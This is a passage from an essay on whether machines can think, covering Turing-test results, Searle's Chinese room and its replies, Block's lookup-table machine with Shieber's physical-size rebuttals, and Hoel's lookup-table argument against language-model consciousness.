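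At about the same time, MacKay argued in *From Mechanism to Mind* that a machine could in principle pass any behavioural test for a mind, but that passing would not guarantee it had one. Machines have since passed some versions of Turing's test. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported a test in which judges talked for five minutes to a person and to OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which the researchers had told to play a particular character. The judges took the model for the human 73 per cent of the time.

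### Searle's Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle gave the kind of argument that Jefferson had left out. He was attacking "strong AI", the view that a computer with the right program literally understands. One program of the time answered questions about short stories. Given a story in which a man is served a burnt hamburger and storms out without paying, it could answer that he did not eat the hamburger.

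Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined being locked in a room with a stock of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which symbols to hand out in response to which others, and identify them only by shape. Unknown to him, the symbols that come in are stories and questions, and the ones he hands out are answers as good as a native speaker's. The argument can be set out like this:

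1. If running the right program were enough for understanding Chinese, anyone who ran that program would understand Chinese.
2. Searle can run any program by following its rules by hand.
3. However well he does so, he does not understand Chinese.
4. Running a program is therefore not enough for understanding.

If Searle's argument works, it covers every program that anyone will ever write, so the limit is permanent. But Searle denied only that a machine could understand solely because it runs a program. He thought machines can obviously think, because people are machines. He also allowed that something made of other materials might have the same powers as a brain, and compared this to the question of whether photosynthesis needs chlorophyll.

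Many critics attack the first premise. According to the systems reply, Searle is only part of a system that also includes the rules, the paper and the stock of symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese even though he does not. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. If critics say that a second, Chinese-speaking system is now inside him, he replies that the English-speaking system knows the stories are about hamburgers, while the Chinese-speaking system knows only that "squiggle squiggle" comes before "squoggle squoggle".

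That answer assumes what the critics deny. The man can correctly answer a question in Chinese about whether the customer ate the hamburger, but if someone then asks him in English what the question was about, he has no idea. His report in English that he understands nothing may be evidence only about the part of him that speaks English. Still, the critics have not shown that anything else in him does understand, and Searle was right that good answers alone can't settle this, because the dispute is over their value as evidence.

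Intuition is also unreliable about the memorised version. A language model with 100 billion adjustable numbers does roughly 200 billion operations for each token it writes. A person doing one operation per second would need more than 6,000 years to produce a single token.

The robot reply is that a computer could understand if it controlled a robot with a camera and limbs, because its symbols would then be connected to things in the world. Searle answered by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols now come from the camera and others move the legs, but he doesn't know this and understands no more than before. Defenders of the systems reply can again say that the robot understands and he does not. Searle's better point is that the robot reply gives up strong AI, since it adds something to the program. But if only a connection to the world is missing, engineers can supply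 it.

Searle denied that even a program that copied every nerve impulse in a Chinese speaker's brain would understand Chinese. He imagined a man who opens and closes valves in a network of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse, and argued that neither the man nor the pipes would understand the language. In a later version, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* calls a "derivation from axioms", he assumed that programs only manipulate symbols by their form, that minds have thoughts with meaning, and that doing the former is not enough for the latter. These assumptions imply that running a program is not enough to have a mind, but anyone who accepts the systems reply will reject the third.

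### A machine that looks up its half of the conversation

Ned Block's argument needs only the much weaker assumption that one particular kind of program is not intelligent. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block considered the view that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. There are only finitely many different conversations that people could type in an hour. In Block's thought experiment, a team of programmers lists every such conversation in which one party's replies are sensible, perhaps by working out what Block's Aunt Bertha would say each time. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with it and types the next line. After the interrogator's second sentence, the machine finds a conversation that begins with all three lines so far, and so on.

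The machine would pass any test of up to an hour, but Block thought that it had "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. Block compared it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other, and who seems to be a genius to anyone who hasn't noticed the method.

The machine is a finite table of the kind McCulloch and Pitts's theorem covers, so Block can agree with von Neumann that a machine can be built to produce any fully described behaviour. The disagreement is about whether a machine that produces the behaviour is therefore intelligent. Block did not rule out intelligent machines. He expected an intelligent machine to have general ways of learning and solving problems, and said that its intelligence would then be its own, just as people's intelligence is their own and not their parents'.

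The table would be far too large to exist. Block started from an estimate of about 10³⁰ grammatical 20-word English sentences and supposed that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations. Storing only one reply to each remark saves a great deal of space, but six remarks by the interrogator still produce 10⁹⁰ branches, or ten billion for every atom in the observable universe.

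*The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) turned this into a reply to Block. An average English word carries about five bits of information, as much as a choice among 32 equally likely words. A table for conversations that carry b bits needs about 2ᵇ entries. Even if the smallest regions of space that physics allows could each store one bit, the observable universe would hold fewer than 10²⁰⁰ bits, and a table that filled it would cover only about 140 words, or less than a minute of speech at normal speed. *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014) reduced the limit to 27 seconds by allowing for the time signals take to cross such a huge store. A table with a radius of one mile and a trillion bits in each cubic centimetre would cover less than six seconds.

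The result hardly depends on the physics, because the table grows so quickly. Even if the universe could hold 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, the conversation could last at most about 800 words.

Interrogators can test a machine's general capacity to converse without trying every possible conversation. Suppose a machine could handle fewer than half of all possible conversations. By Shieber's calculation, its chance of handling more than three quarters of 1,000 chosen at random would be at most about one in 10²⁷. A machine that does this well almost certainly has the general capacity, and it can't have got it from a table. So without looking inside the machine, interrogators can use its behaviour, together with some physics, to rule out at least one way of producing that behaviour.

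The same arithmetic applies to today's language models. A model with a trillion adjustable numbers of 16 bits each stores about 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. A table of that size could cover only about nine words of conversation, so a model that converses sensibly for five minutes on any subject is not looking up whole conversations. It might still rely on shortcuts that fall well short of intelligence. Block suggested that a smaller table combined with some conversational tricks might do as well as most people, because people get bored and misread things.

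Block had anticipated the objection about size and answered that the machine only has to be logically possible. If intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly, nothing could have that capacity without being intelligent, even in a universe with different physics. Someone can amend the definition to exclude machines that need exponentially large stores, but it then refers to how the machine works inside, as Block argued it should. Shieber agrees that Block is right in principle. So Block's machine refutes the original definition, but it gives no reason to doubt the intelligence of any machine that could physically exist.

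*On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014) also objects to how Block fills the table, and argues that conscious beings must not create it by acting out the replies. Block had said that the machine would be just as unintelligent if the table had arisen by cosmic accident, because looking up a line is so simple.

### An argument from tables to consciousness

*A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (Hoel, 2025) also relies on a lookup table. In Hoel's account, scientists would test a theory of consciousness by comparing what it predicts from a system's inner workings with what they infer from the system's reports and behaviour. If they replaced a language model with a lookup table that gave exactly the same replies, they would infer the same experiences as before. If the theory is about inner workings, its prediction would change and no longer match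 the inference, which Hoel counts as refuting it. If the theory is only about behaviour, its predictions could never differ from the inferences, so no experiment could refute it and Hoel calls it trivial. Hoel concludes that no theory worth having could classify language models as conscious, and that they are therefore not conscious.

Hoel argues that this argument doesn't apply to people because they never stop learning, whereas the numbers in a language model are fixed while it is in use. Hoel doesn't rule out conscious machines, and suggests that continual learning could change the conclusion. In that case the limit would apply only to one design, and engineers are already trying to build models that keep learning.

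julianrdcosta's blog post *Any Realizable Implementation of a Sufficiently Large Lookup Table Must Be Conscious* makes an objection like Shieber's, that nobody could ever build the table. This doesn't fully answer Hoel, who also considers replacing the model with the shortest program that gives the same replies, which can't be longer than the model's own program. But anyone who agrees with Block that a table's replies are misleading won't treat them as evidence of experience, so swapping the model for a table doesn't refute a theory on which only the model is conscious. Hoel's last step is also open to doubt, because even if no testable theory could imply that a model is conscious, it might be conscious in a way that science can't test.

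### What each kind of criterion allows

Shieber compares one side's idea of intelligence to fluency in Italian and the other's to a bad cold. Someone who speaks perfect Italian for an hour can't be faking fluency, because fluency is speaking like that, but a child can fake a cold by coughing, because a cold is the hidden infection that causes the cough.

If thinking is like fluency, a doubter can state exactly what machines cannot do, and engineers can try to build a machine that does it. One such claim, that no possible machine could pass a conversation test of fixed length, is false because Block's table would pass. Pruss (2024) likewise argues that we can know without experiment that some machine could pass the Turing test.

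If thinking depends on what happens inside a machine rather than on how it performs, neither success nor failure at a task can settle whether machines can think. Showing that the limit is permanent would require a theory of what understanding or experience consists of, and a proof that no machine could have it. Showing that a machine had overcome the limit would also require such a theory, because without one nobody would know what to look for inside the machine. Searle held that a thinking machine must have causal powers equal to the brain's, but his theory is incomplete because he did not say which powers those are. A theory would also have to distinguish understanding from experience, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* points out, a robot might be as conscious as a dog without understanding language.

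People who hold this view don't regard its resistance to testing as a defect. Whether something is in pain does not depend on whether anyone can find out, and judging by behaviour alone sometimes gives the wrong answer even for people. In 2006 Adrian Owen and colleagues described a woman diagnosed as being in a vegetative state. When they asked her to imagine playing tennis, a scan showed the same pattern of brain activity as in healthy volunteers, although her behaviour had not suggested that she was aware. Whether a machine feels pain can also matter a great deal, however well it performs, because people may have duties to a machine that can suffer.

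They also deny that they must always supply a theory. Block pointed out that if someone's definition of life implied that paper clips are alive, anyone could reject it without knowing what life is. This argument can justify rejecting a definition of intelligence, but it doesn't show that a machine that works nothing like a lookup table lacks intelligence, or that all later machines will lack it.

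The word "think" covers both abilities, such as proving theorems and planning, and feelings, such as pain and pleasure. A machine that keeps succeeding on new problems has the abilities, whatever is going on inside it. But a machine that acts as if it is in pain may not feel any, and nobody yet has a theory good enough to show that a machine feels pain or pleasure, or that no machine could.
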